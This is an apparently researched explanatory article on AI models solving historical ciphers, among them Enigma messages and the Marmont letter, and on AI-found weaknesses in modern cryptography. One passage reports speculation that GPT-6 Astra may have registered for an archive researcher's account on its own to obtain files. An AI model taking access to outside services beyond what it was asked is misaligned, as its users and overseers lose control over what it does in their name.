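The T column starts with the 135th letter of the message, A. The next letter of the keyword is R, whose column comes thirteenth and starts with the 108th letter, V. The first pair is therefore AV, which stands for E in the grid. The next two pairs give I and N, completing the German word *ein*.

The message reports that an English cruiser had reached Sevastopol, in Crimea, and that an Allied squadron would follow on the 26th. Two letters are wrong. The German word for "arrived" ends in G instead of F, and the date of the cruiser's arrival reads S4 instead of a number. Errors like these are common in intercepted radio messages, because one misheard Morse letter is enough to spoil a pair.

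The log of HMS Canterbury confirms that the cruiser arrived in Sevastopol on 24 November, two days before an Allied squadron.

No named specialist seems to have reviewed the result. prinz says only that, as far as prinz knows, the message hadn't been decoded before, and Williams adds "if this decoding is correct". Even so, the solution is hardly in doubt. Without a known keyword, a codebreaker would have to choose among about 10^17 orders for the 19 columns and then work out the grid. GPT-6 Astra only had to choose from a published list of keys. The key it chose produced a German sentence that matches the log of a British cruiser, whereas a wrong key would have produced 85 letters of gibberish. It is less certain that the message was previously unsolved, since someone may have read it earlier without publishing the result.

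### Two Enigma messages

Carter Leffen's Enigma message gave Church the idea of trying the Marmont letter. It was harder to solve than the radio message because no list of keys contained the answer. The message came from a collection on CryptoCellar, a website run by the cipher historian Frode Weierud. CryptoCellar's *Breaking German Wehrmacht Ciphers* says that Weierud and his colleague Geoff Sullivan broke their first message from this collection in 2003. The messages are on the original German forms, so the two men rarely had to worry about interception errors, but they had to read the radio operators' handwriting and sometimes introduced mistakes of their own.

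Codebreakers know the message as MVUEH, after its first group of letters. It dates from 10 July 1941 and has 82 letters.

An Enigma machine looks like a typewriter with a set of lamps. When the operator presses a key, current runs through a plugboard, which swaps pairs of letters, and three wheels, which scramble them further. The current then lights the lamp for the enciphered letter. At least one wheel turns with every key press, so the same letter comes out differently each time. In the usual wartime setup, the operator chose three wheels from a set of five and connected ten pairs of letters on the plugboard. That gives roughly 1.6 × 10^20 settings, far too many to try one by one.

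Modern codebreakers often attack Enigma messages with programs that gradually improve a trial setting, much as the solver did with the Marmont letter. This works badly on very short messages because they don't contain enough German to show whether a setting is improving. GPT-6 Astra used a crib instead, as the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park did during World War II.

*GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Weierud's account of how the model guessed part of a message's text. Leffen only asked the model whether it could break any of the unbroken messages on the website. It picked MVUEH, number 172 in the collection, and suspected that number 173, a solved message called SIPVX, was about the same subject. SIPVX contains the place name Rosenow twice in a row. German operators often repeated place names to prevent mistakes, so the model guessed that ROSENOW ROSENOW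 would also appear in MVUEH.

It still had to find where the crib belonged in the message. An Enigma never turns a letter into itself, so the crib can't go anywhere that lines up one of its letters with the same letter in the ciphertext. Without a separator between the two names, the crib has 14 letters and could start at 69 places. This rule should eliminate about 29 of them by chance, leaving around 40.

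The model then wrote a software version of the Bombe, the machine that Bletchley Park used to test cribs. A Bombe tries one position of the wheels at a time and assumes one plugboard connection, such as R to A. Together with the crib, that assumption implies other connections. If the wheels are in the wrong position, these soon contradict each other, for instance by connecting A to both R and K. The program can then reject the position without checking trillions of possible plugboards. Three wheels chosen from five can be arranged in 60 orders, each with 17,576 starting positions, which gives about a million combinations. Testing each combination with the crib at 40 places in the message takes about 42 million trials, which is easy for a modern computer.

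Weierud confirmed that the model had found the correct key and plaintext. He was most astonished that it had done so "entirely on its own". He and his colleagues were still studying its logs a week later.

The model depended on an earlier solution by a person. *Codebreaker's Honours Roll* (Sullivan and Weierud, 2011, since extended) credits Alex Shovkoplyas with breaking SIPVX in June 2017. Stations in one network normally used the same key for a day, so the SIPVX key should also have decrypted MVUEH if both messages came from the same network on the same day. It evidently didn't, perhaps because the sender of MVUEH used another key or made a mistake.

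While working, GPT-6 Astra correctly cited two files from the German federal archives that aren't on Weierud's website. In a comment under Schneier's post, Weierud wrote that he didn't know where the model had found them. He thought it might have registered for a researcher's account, though he wasn't sure the archive allows chatbots to do that. Only Leffen has the complete logs. Weierud doubts that the files mattered to the solution.

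A second Enigma message was solved on 20 September, this time by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Weierud reported it in the same comment without naming the person who ran the model. The message, FMNGI, has only 63 letters. The crib was the surname Hartjenstein with an X on either side, a signature that appears on many of the messages. A signature is an even better crib than a place name because it nearly always comes at the end, so the codebreaker hardly has to search for its position.

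These two messages were left over from a collection that had already been mostly read. CryptoCellar's *German Army Enigma Messages* lists 29 messages, not including these two, that Weierud's group couldn't break in 2003 and 2004. By 1 August 2026, weeks before Leffen's attempt, 24 of them had been solved, and three of the other five may not be Enigma messages. One of the 24 was solved in July 2026, when researchers found a second copy in the German archives. The old copy had so many wrong letters that it couldn't be deciphered into readable German, and more skill or computing would not easily have made up for that.

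### How much of Tomokiyo's list has been solved?

Tomokiyo told AFP in October that AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. The Straits Times, which carried the story, also reported "dozens of new solutions", some of them from users of Anthropic's models. Neither gave an exact count, but Daniel Bourdeau's thirty or more full and partial readings suggest that "dozens" is fair.

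The change was sudden. In February, Tomokiyo wrote on Cryptiana that AI had failed at a simple puzzle from a Japanese television series. The viewer has to break a large number into its prime factors, whose exponents are 5, 14, 9, 7, 13 and 1. These spell ENIGMA if 1 stands for A, 2 for B and so on. At the time, researchers were testing general models on fairly easy material. *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, for example, used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on postcards that mostly had one sign per letter.

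People were still solving entries on the list without such models that winter. One was a 1574 letter from Charles de Danzay, the French ambassador to Denmark, with an enciphered paragraph that may have been too short to break by analysis. Sergey Ryabov found a 1578 letter from Danzay on which somebody had written the plaintext in the margin, and used it to reconstruct the cipher.

Several of the unsolved entries were centuries old. In April, Cryptiana still listed three ciphers from the correspondence of Emperor Charles V, including a letter from about 1521. Tomokiyo invited readers to look for a match in a collection of the emperor's known ciphers. The list also included Le Tellier's letter of 1657, a letter of 1758 connected with Adam Starhemberg, and John Armstrong's letter to Madison of 1808. If AI has since solved most of the list, it has probably solved some of these, but AFP's story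 describes only how the Marmont letter was solved.

It is also unclear how thoroughly anyone has checked the solutions. Tomokiyo maintains the list by himself, and dozens of solutions in about a month are a lot for one person to verify, especially in several languages. In the spring he had posted solutions to two other ciphers of Charles V, produced by another codebreaker's program, and added that someone who knew Spanish well still needed to look at them. "Cracked" may therefore mean quite different things in different entries.

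### What do the solved ciphers have in common?

In all the well-documented cases, the model started with something people had already found or published: the books themselves for the Urquhart poems, a list of German keys for the radio message, a place name and a signature from earlier solutions for the Enigma messages, and Tant's partial key for the Marmont letter. The models combined this material and persistently tried many possibilities, without needing a new kind of codebreaking. This fits Schneier's comment that AI is good at tasks with "lots of searching and testing". Jaff makes a similar point about the Distich, where the answer was simple and the model kept searching until it found it.

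The solutions are also easy to check. A reader can count words in Urquhart's book, apply the keyword to the radio message or type the Enigma text into a simulator. Easy checking also helped the models, which could test their guesses and discard the bad ones.

The successes don't show how well AI would do on an unsolved cipher chosen at random. Claude Fable 5.1 picked the Distich after giving up on other candidates, and GPT-6 Astra picked MVUEH because it looked the most promising. The number of failures is unknown. The models have reportedly solved more than half of Tomokiyo's list, which is better evidence because nobody compiled the list with AI in mind.

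Of the documented ciphers, only the Marmont letter and Urquhart's poems are more than 200 years old, although headlines suggest that all of them are centuries old. The radio message is 108 years old and the Enigma messages are 85. The oldest ciphers were not the hardest to solve. Anyone with the right book and the right idea could have read the Distich in an afternoon, while the much younger MVUEH required a simulated Enigma, a simulated Bombe and a lucky guess about a place name.

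## What could codebreaking software do before, and which ciphers still resist?

Before autumn 2026, programs could find the key to a difficult old cipher, but people did most of the other work. They had to copy out the signs, identify the type of cipher and, very often, find a second document that revealed part of the answer. The chatbots of early 2026 could read only easy ciphers. Even the newest models have left some ciphers unsolved, probably because there is too little text or nothing to compare it with.

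### Charles V's letter of 1547

In February 1547 the Holy Roman Emperor Charles V sent a cipher letter to Jean de Saint-Mauris, his ambassador at the French court. Cécile Pierrot, a codebreaker at INRIA, France's national institute for computer science, heard a rumour of it at a dinner party in Nancy in about 2019. She eventually found it in the basement of the city's historic library, according to a news story quoted in Language Log's *Decoding an emperor's letter*.

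Charles V's letter has three pages and about 120 different signs. According to Hiru News, Pierrot and her colleagues took six months to work out the key, finishing in 2022. She put the signs into a Python program for statistical analysis, according to a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Charles V of Spain Secret Code Cracked* (2022). The statistics weren't enough, so the team brought in Camille Desenclos, a historian who knew the diplomatic ciphers of the period.

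One of the signs looked like a pin, and Desenclos worked out that it meant Henry VIII of England. The French year then began at Easter, so a letter from what is now February 1547 would be dated 1546. The corrected year places the letter a few weeks after Henry's death, when an ambassador would expect to read about him. The team also found another letter from the ambassador's correspondence with some of the plaintext in the margin, which gave them reliable values for some of the signs.

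The computer was used mostly for counting. The deciphered text showed that the emperor was terrified that an Italian mercenary in French service was about to assassinate him.

### Mary Stuart's letters

Software did more of the work in 2023, when computer scientist George Lasry, music professor Norbert Biermann and Satoshi Tomokiyo, who later checked the Marmont letter, deciphered more than fifty letters by Mary Stuart, Queen of Scots. Mary wrote them between 1578 and 1584, while she was a prisoner in England. According to Cryptiana, the French national library had kept the letters for centuries without recognizing them as hers. Its catalogue listed them among Italian papers.

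According to *Attention-Augmented LSTMs for Automatic Homophonic Ciphertext Decipherment* (Bruton, Beloucif and Megyesi, 2026), the solver used simulated annealing, the same search method that GPT-6 Astra later used on the Marmont letter. Because of the catalogue, the team first tried Italian, which produced nothing. French produced fragments with feminine word forms, complaints about captivity and the name of Walsingham, Queen Elizabeth's spymaster. From these, the three men realized who had written the letters. They still had to work out the signs for words and names themselves.

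Mary's cipher was about as complicated as Marmont's. A batch of her letters on which Lasry later trained a transcription program has 157 different signs, two more than the Marmont letter. But the batch contains over 20,000 marks in total, about fifteen times as many as the Marmont letter. With that much text, a solver can break the cipher without a partial key.

### William Perwich's letter of 1670

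The third case began as a public challenge. On 4 August 2025 Ruth Selman of the National Archives in London published a blog post about a letter that William Perwich, an English agent in Paris, had sent to Lord Arlington on 9 April 1670. One paragraph was a block of apparently random letters.

Each letter occurred about as often as it does in ordinary English, which suggested a transposition cipher. This type of cipher keeps the letters of the message but changes their order, usually by rearranging the columns of a grid, as in the second step of the ADFGVX cipher.

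Tomokiyo posted a transcription on 19 September. He counted exactly 500 letters and tried various grid sizes by hand, looking for one that would put every Q next to a U, but found none. Perwich had used eight Qs, far too many for a text of this length, and six of them were near the right-hand margin. On 27 September Biermann suggested that each line of the cipher was one column of the grid, and that Perwich had filled the ends of the lines with meaningless letters. Only the first 21 letters of each line belonged to the message, so about 80 of Tomokiyo's 500 were padding.

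This left 20 columns to put in order. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, but a program doesn't have to try them all. It can set two columns side by side and check whether the 21 resulting pairs of letters look like English. There are only 20 × 19 = 380 ways to do this, and the ones that look most like English show which columns were neighbours.

Lasry ran his solver on 28 September and got a promising text at once. Biermann then removed one column and rearranged some others, and Lasry supplied two letters that Perwich had left out by mistake. By then the team had solved 90 to 95% of the text. While they were polishing it, Matthew Brown, who had solved the cipher alone, emailed them. His version was almost identical, but at the end he read "boast of a hall" where the team read "boast of an alliance".

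In *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years*, Selman credits the solution to the team's software "along with extensive manual work". The message reports that Louis XIV's soldiers were grumbling and that his mistresses had too much influence. The Venetian ambassador reported the same gossip on the same day, which is good independent evidence that the decipherment is correct.

In 2025, software could find the order of the message's columns within a day, once a person had realized that the ends of the lines were padding. Five code numbers in the message are still unread. Selman thinks nobody can break them without the key, although the context suggests that 97 means the Dutch and 40 means England.

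### Teaching a program to copy the signs

In all these cases, somebody first had to copy out the cipher, which is slow. Hiru News reports that Pierrot typically needs a day to transcribe a two-page letter with unfamiliar symbols. Much of the specialised AI research has therefore gone into transcription. Desenclos and Pierrot (2026), in *Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Historical Cryptology*, count eleven AI papers among the 27 from that June's HistoCrypt conference.

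Lasry tested his transcription method on the Borg cipher, a 408-page manuscript of secret remedies in the Vatican library. Megyesi and others had deciphered it years earlier, so he could concentrate on transcribing it. He transcribed five pages by hand, about 1,500 marks, in three and a half hours. He then trained a program on them for six minutes and had it transcribe the next five pages. Correcting its mistakes took 45 minutes. After more training, the five pages after that took 20 minutes to correct.

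Researchers measure such programs by their character error rate:

error rate = (wrong signs + missing signs + extra signs) / number of signs in the correct text

The error rate of Lasry's programs on the Borg cipher fell from 11% after the first round to 5% after the third. With 20,000 marks to learn from, the programs reached 1.2% on another manuscript, the Copiale cipher, and 2.5% on Mary Stuart's letters. The press accounts of the Marmont letter contain no comparable figure for GPT-6 Astra.

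The method suits large collections. The first batch Lasry copied by hand was longer than the whole Marmont letter, so a codebreaker would have finished copying the letter before the program had enough to learn from. Lasry is also working on a general program for unfamiliar ciphers. It finds 90 to 95% of the signs on a page but is less good at telling which are the same.

### From picture to plaintext in one step

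Other researchers want to skip transcription, because a mistake there spoils the decipherment. They have mostly worked with the Copiale cipher, a 105-page eighteenth-century German manuscript about the rituals of a secret society, which Kevin Knight, Beáta Megyesi and Christiane Schaefer deciphered in 2011. It is a homophonic cipher with about 100 signs, in which several signs can stand for the same letter, although Hiru News says it has one symbol per letter.

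Oliveros-Blanco and colleagues compared two programs. One transcribed the signs and then deciphered them, and the other produced the German text directly from the picture. They trained both on 115,000 artificial lines, made by printing old German books in a Copiale font and adding stains and faded ink. Both programs got over 90% of the characters right on artificial lines, but on the real manuscript the two-step program got only 40% right and the direct one 51%.

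Kang and colleagues did much better with the direct method. They trained an existing handwriting-reading program on 66,492 lines of ordinary modern handwriting, then on 1,269 real lines of the Copiale manuscript, each paired with its German plaintext. The character error rate on new lines was 11%, compared with 46% without the modern handwriting. About a third of the words still contained a mistake.

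Neither program can break a cipher whose key is lost, because both learn a known key from examples paired with the decoded text. They could help a library that has a thousand pages in a solved cipher but nobody to decode them.

The neural network that Bruton and colleagues built for homophonic ciphers has a similar limit. They made artificial ciphertexts from English and Swedish texts of 1500 to 1899, with every key drawn from one shared pool of signs. For example, if the pool assigns 1, 2, 3 and 4 to A, one key might use 1, 2 and 3 for A and another 2, 3 and 4, but no key uses any of these numbers for anything else. The network scored at least 0.98 out of 1 in every test, even on texts of 50 letters or with 5% copying errors.

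The network failed on ciphertexts from outside the pool, as the researchers expected. They suggest using it to check whether a newly found letter belongs to a known family of ciphers, since good plaintext would show that it does. There was no such pool for the Marmont letter, only Tant's partial key.

Megyesi's team came closest to what GPT-6 Astra did in September. By May 2026 the team had a chatbot that combined transcription, codebreaking programs and language models trained on historical texts. Hiru News reports that the chatbot deciphered a 500-sign extract from the Borg cipher in just over 29 minutes, translated it into English and explained why the solution was plausible. It also quickly deciphered two other ciphers. The team had already solved all three, and the Borg cipher is easy, with a single sign for each letter.

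### GPT-5.2 and the enciphered postcards

In early 2026, Eugen Antal, Tomáš Pavuk and Pavol Zajac of the Slovak University of Technology tested ordinary ChatGPT models for *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*. They took their material from an online collection of 988 postcards, mostly from the early twentieth century, whose senders had hidden their messages from the postman or their families. Of the 1,010 pictures they sorted by type, 836 showed substitution ciphers, which replace letters with other signs.

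They then gave typical postcards to GPT-4o, which was already old, and GPT-5.2, which was then OpenAI's best model. They began with short prompts and added hints when a model got stuck.

| Type of postcard | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers for letters (1 = A, 2 = B) | many copying errors, a few words read | read with a few small mistakes |
| Pigpen cipher | could not copy the signs | copied them after hints, read them once it had the key |
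| Mixed letters, numbers and symbols | could not copy the signs | copied them with errors, read five words |
| Ordinary letters written in columns | read most of them, but not the rotated part | read almost everything |
| Stretched, upside-down lettering | failed | succeeded only after the researchers fed back an image it had already corrected |

The pigpen cipher replaces each letter with the part of a noughts-and-crosses grid that surrounds it, with or without a dot. The grid has several common versions, and the postcard used one that GPT-5.2 didn't try first. GPT-5.2 succeeded when the researchers showed it the key or told it to look for another version online, but failed when they told it to find the key by brute force.

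Once someone has copied the signs correctly, a pigpen message has one sign per letter, and an ordinary solver can usually break six lines of it in seconds. GPT-5.2 could write and run programs, but it failed to build a working solver. The first pigpen prompt took 15 to 25 minutes, later ones often took half an hour or more, and on some tasks the model ran out of space before it reached an answer.

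The researchers describe their work as a case study and give no success rates, because one or two postcards of each type are too few to estimate them. The postcards were online, so they might have been in the models' training data, but most had no published solution, and the mistakes don't look like the result of memorization.

### What changed by September

According to Cryptiana, AI failed a puzzle in February that consisted of a 36-digit number whose prime factors are all 13 or smaller. A few lines of code can factor it instantly, but a chatbot that tries to do the division without running code will probably make a mistake. Tomokiyo didn't name the model or say whether it could run code.

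In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) wanted a cipher that language models couldn't break, because they were studying how models learn an unfamiliar language. They swapped the letters of French, Turkish and eight other languages one for one. The models couldn't undo the swap even with step-by-step instructions. Most of the study used GPT-5.1, apparently without a codebreaking program.

These results were out of date within months. Claude Fable 5.1 had solved the Cyphral Distich by the end of August, as Jaff reported, and in the next three weeks GPT-6 Astra deciphered an Enigma message and the Marmont letter. The Marmont letter required everything GPT-5.2 had failed at on the postcards: copying invented symbols from a poor picture, writing a working solver, and continuing for hours without losing track of the task.

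The search method was no better than before, since Lasry's team had used it on Mary Stuart's similar cipher three years earlier. For a collection of 100,000 signs, Lasry's tools are probably still the better choice, because they record each sign's position on the page and let a person correct mistakes quickly.

### Too little text

Tomokiyo told AFP in October that "some tough problems" remained on his list and might stay unsolved for years. He didn't name them, but he explained in The Straits Times that AI has less relevant data to help with them.

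Often a cipher still resists because there is too little text, and a better model that searches faster can't fix that. When Tomokiyo posted a 1657 letter from the French minister Le Tellier, he warned that it might be too short to solve. His transcription has about 200 marks and some 95 different signs, so each sign appears about twice on average, compared with more than eight times in the Marmont letter. Some of the signs probably stand for syllables or words, which makes the letter even harder to solve.

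The two short ciphers of the Zodiac killer are extreme examples. One has 32 marks and 29 different signs. By Shannon's formula, with 4.7 bits for each sign and 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, a codebreaker would need

29 × 4.7 / 3.2 ≈ 43 letters

to be left with a single sensible solution, and the message has only 32. The other is supposed to contain the killer's name. It has 13 marks and eight signs, for which the formula gives about 12 letters, so in theory it is just long enough. But names are less predictable than ordinary English, and many different ones fit. Only outside evidence could show which is right.

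### No related letters

A second document can make up for a short text, as it did with the Danzay letter of 1574. A recovered key can also be used to read other letters in the same cipher. In September 2025 Tomokiyo reconstructed the 1520s cipher of Alonso Sanchez, one of Charles V's ambassadors. He expected it to make many other letters readable, including two from his own list of unsolved ciphers.

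John Armstrong's 1808 letter to James Madison remains unsolved. Many of Armstrong's letters can be read with a key that historians rebuilt from decoded copies, but this one uses a different code. If its numbers mostly stand for whole words, a solver can't use the kind of letter patterns that made the Marmont cipher solvable. As of October 2025, Tomokiyo didn't know whether the drawn symbols among the numbers were shorthand or another cipher. Finding a second letter in the same code would probably help more than improving the software.

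### Kryptos and the problem of mistakes

Some ciphers may be unsolved because whoever enciphered them made mistakes. Kryptos, a sculpture by Jim Sanborn at CIA headquarters, has carried four enciphered texts since 1990. Codebreakers solved three of them long ago, but by November 2025 no one had solved the fourth, the 97-letter K4, from Sanborn's published hints. The researcher Richard Bean suspects that K4 contains encryption errors and is "not a fair challenge", and Tomokiyo thinks he may well be right.

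Perwich made mistakes too, but his grid had more than 400 letters and a familiar design, so Lasry could see where two letters were missing. When a cipher has only 97 letters and its method is unknown, a codebreaker may try the right method, get nonsense because of such a mistake, and give up.

Early AI made things worse for Sanborn. People sent him so many meaningless chatbot solutions that the total reached tens of thousands, and he began charging $50 to look at one. In September 2025 two writers, Jaret Kobek and Richard Byrne, found the plaintext of K4 among his papers at the Smithsonian. They decided not to publish it, and the papers didn't reveal the method. That November an anonymous bidder paid $963,000 for the secret and Sanborn's archive. At that point the public still couldn't see the plaintext, and nobody outside Sanborn's circle could explain the method.

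### Unknown languages and possible hoaxes

The Voynich manuscript, a fifteenth-century illustrated book in an otherwise unknown script, has plenty of text, but nobody knows what language it is in, or whether it is in a language at all. A solver that scores its results against French or Latin has no valid comparison if the plaintext is in neither. *List of ciphertexts* still listed the manuscript as unsolved in March 2026, along with the Rohonc Codex, another book in a strange script.

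The same difficulty applies to ancient writing that was never meant to be secret. Hiru News mentions the Phaistos Disc, a clay disc from Crete, and Linear A. Linear A is a script for an unknown language that is probably not Greek, although Hiru News calls it an early Greek language. The disc's language is also unknown, and its text is very short, with only about 240 signs.

An unsolved cipher may also contain no message. The three Beale ciphers, published in a Virginia pamphlet in 1885, supposedly lead to buried treasure. An early reader solved the second by numbering the words of the Declaration of Independence and replacing each number in the cipher with the first letter of the matching word. In 2014 Malte Nuhn and colleagues wrote a program that solved it automatically, as Bruton and colleagues note. The first cipher, which supposedly gives the treasure's location, would be hard to solve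 even if it is genuine, because its 520 numbers include about 300 different ones.

The codebreaker Jim Gillogly argued in 1980 that the first Beale cipher isn't a real message. Decoding it with the Declaration of Independence produces mostly nonsense, but one stretch runs from A to P almost in alphabetical order, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Gillogly concluded that the author had probably picked numbers from the Declaration without any message in mind, then grown bored and worked through the alphabet. People who believe there is a message have suggested that the author enciphered it twice. A model could test many forms of that idea, but failing to find a message wouldn't prove that there is none.

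## Does this threaten the encryption in use today?

Decoding the Marmont letter doesn't threaten today's encryption, because the letter's cipher has almost nothing in common with the encryption in a phone or a bank's website. But AI models also worked directly on modern cryptography in 2026, and those results give more reason for concern. In December the US government said that AI companies had found weaknesses in some systems now in use. It saw no immediate and widespread threat, but it hasn't named the systems.

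### Why old methods fail on a modern cipher

The Marmont cipher leaves patterns of French in the ciphertext, so the solver could improve its key a little at a time. A key with 150 of the 155 signs correct gives French with some odd spellings, and one with 100 correct still gives recognizable fragments.

AES, a cipher that the United States adopted as a standard in 2001, protects much of today's stored data and internet traffic. It divides a message into blocks of 16 characters and mixes each block repeatedly with a secret key, until every bit of the output depends on every bit of the block and the key. Changing one letter of Eugène's message would have changed one mark on the page, whereas changing one letter in an AES block changes about half of the 128 output bits, and nobody without the key can predict which ones.

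Decrypting a message with an AES key that has 127 of its 128 bits right produces gibberish, just as a completely wrong key does. A program like the one that solved the Marmont letter would get no sign that it was close to the right key.

AES is stronger than the Marmont cipher, even though its shortest version has only 2^128 possible keys and the Marmont cipher has about 2^711, because nobody knows a way to break AES that is much better than trying the keys one by one. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need more than ten trillion years to try all 2^128 AES keys.

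Guessing part of the plaintext doesn't help much either. A guessed place name was enough to break the Enigma message MVUEH, but modern ciphers are designed to keep the key safe even from an attacker who has plenty of plaintext and the matching ciphertext.

Cryptographers trust AES because they have attacked it for a quarter of a century without finding a practical weakness, but nobody has proved that it has no usable pattern. An AI model much better at such attacks would therefore matter a great deal, but the decoding of the Marmont letter is no evidence that one exists.

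### Encryption without a shared table

Eugène and Marmont needed copies of the same table, so someone had to deliver one to Dalmatia. Almost all encryption required a shared secret like this from Roman times until 1977, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*. That year, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced RSA, in which each user publishes one key and keeps another private. Public-key methods let a browser and a website that have never been in contact agree on a secret key for a cipher such as AES, even if someone is listening.

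RSA depends on a problem in arithmetic. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is believed to be very hard. For example, multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quicker than starting from 3,233 and finding 53 and 61. When the product has 617 digits, the usual minimum today, no known method can find the primes fast enough on an ordinary computer. Someone who discovered such a method could calculate the private key, even if the software contained no mistakes.

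Breaking RSA would require better mathematics or far more computing power. Knowing which letters tend to follow one another in French would not help.

On 19 October, TechRadar's *Is it suspicious that such an obvious thing wasn't discovered* nevertheless paired the Marmont letter with a report that Claude had been testing elliptic-curve encryption, and called both breakthroughs. Elliptic-curve encryption is another public-key method, which does much the same job as RSA with shorter keys and protects a large share of web traffic. The headline refers to "old encryption mysteries", which fits the letter but not a system that people use every day. Cryptographers routinely test such systems, and testing one doesn't mean that anyone has broken it.

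### Records, rejected designs and old RSA keys

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two attacks on modern cryptography found with Claude Mythos Preview, neither of which affected a system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures. The other worked on a version of AES with fewer rounds of mixing than the real one. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green judged the two attacks very different in quality.

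In a benchmark from the same month, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, five leading models broke between 65% and 86% of the designs already known to be breakable. They also broke between six and twelve full-strength designs with no known practical attack. The second result is more worrying, but neither covers the systems in real use, which the benchmark puts in a separate category, its most secure.

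In September, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number that had long been a public challenge. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, notes that ordinary computers still cannot factor RSA-2048. Writing about the earlier record, RSA-260, Scientific American also noted that real RSA keys have at least about 2,000 bits.

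The work needed to factor a number grows much faster than its length. By the textbook formula for the best published factoring method, a 1024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and a 2048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much as the 896-bit one.

This is also why specialists had considered 1024-bit RSA too weak for years before Google DeepMind's AI agents studied it. Working with human cryptographers, the agents found ways to forge signatures made with such keys, and to factor the keys, using less computation than before. Kovacs (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. The new attacks are a good reason to replace old equipment that still uses the short keys, but they don't affect up-to-date websites.

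### Anthropic's results on lattices

A large quantum computer, if someone builds one, could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Post-quantum cryptography is meant to withstand such a machine. NIST, the American standards agency, has chosen two main post-quantum systems, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

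On 30 November Anthropic published a set of lattice results found with unreleased Claude models. The most important was a new attack, for a quantum computer, on the type of lattice problem behind NIST's two standards. Rumours had been spreading for days that an AI company had broken RSA-2048. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Elon Musk repeated them and that Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining the claim. The published results had nothing to do with breaking RSA.

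The best outside review is CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a panel of 21 experts from universities such as MIT and Stanford. Anthropic had shown the work to several of them two weeks earlier. The panel concluded that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far from practical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for the new attack to break the smallest versions of the standards. NIST intended the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as AES with 2^128 possible keys, so for now the earlier attacks remain far more efficient.

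Cryptographers took it seriously because of how its cost grows. Let *n* be the size of the blocks from which the lattice is built. An exponential cost, such as 2^*n*, rises from 2^256 to 2^512 when *n* doubles from 256 to 512. The new attack has a "quasi-polynomial" cost, and the simplest example of that is

*n*^(log₂ *n*)

This rises only from 2^64 to 2^81 over the same range, so larger blocks would add much less protection against a quantum computer than people had believed.

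These figures only illustrate the growth. The attack's real formula has additional factors in the exponent, and multiplying the exponent by just 16 turns 2^64 into 2^1024. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and get stronger by using more blocks, so the theoretical improvement doesn't apply directly to them.

CIRG expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether that will make the standards easier to break. It still recommends moving to post-quantum systems, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the older systems they replace. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can and to combine systems that depend on different mathematics.

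Anthropic's work was partly reassuring. The company found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers, and some of its results strengthen the case for lattices with less internal structure.

Other specialists reached similar conclusions. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, wrote for the security firm Trail of Bits that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, described the mathematics behind the standards as only slightly weaker. The cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson (2026) was a little more worried. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, he saw no immediate threat but thought it would be wrong to dismiss the discovery.

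NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also told organizations to adopt those standards faster, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

### The weaknesses that nobody will name

A different set of discoveries was more serious. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The three bodies said the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum systems.

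In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so a software update can't remove them without changing the mathematics. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

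Neither the government nor the companies have said which systems are affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded from the NSA's wording that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might still work as a stopgap. He is a cryptography engineer who knows how to read such documents, but no official has confirmed his inference. If he is right, the weakness is in the same family of systems that TechRadar reported Claude testing in October, though nothing public connects the two.

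Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no catastrophe is imminent. Outsiders can't check this, and the companies' plans are probably a better clue than their reassurance. They have moved the replacement of their own encryption forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests a real problem that they expect to have months to fix.

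The risk also depends on how long a message must stay secret. Eugène's list of armies was of little use to Austria after a few weeks, but a medical record or diplomatic message sent today may need protection for decades. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so even an attack that is years away could expose messages sent now.

### Long searches and checkable answers

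In both the decipherment of the letter and the work on modern systems, a model tries a great many ideas, tests them and throws most of them away. Schneier had already noticed the same strength in AI's work on mathematics. The researcher Lukasz Olejnik calls his own version "AI grinding". He says the model proposes hypotheses aggressively and the researchers trust none of them until they have checked.

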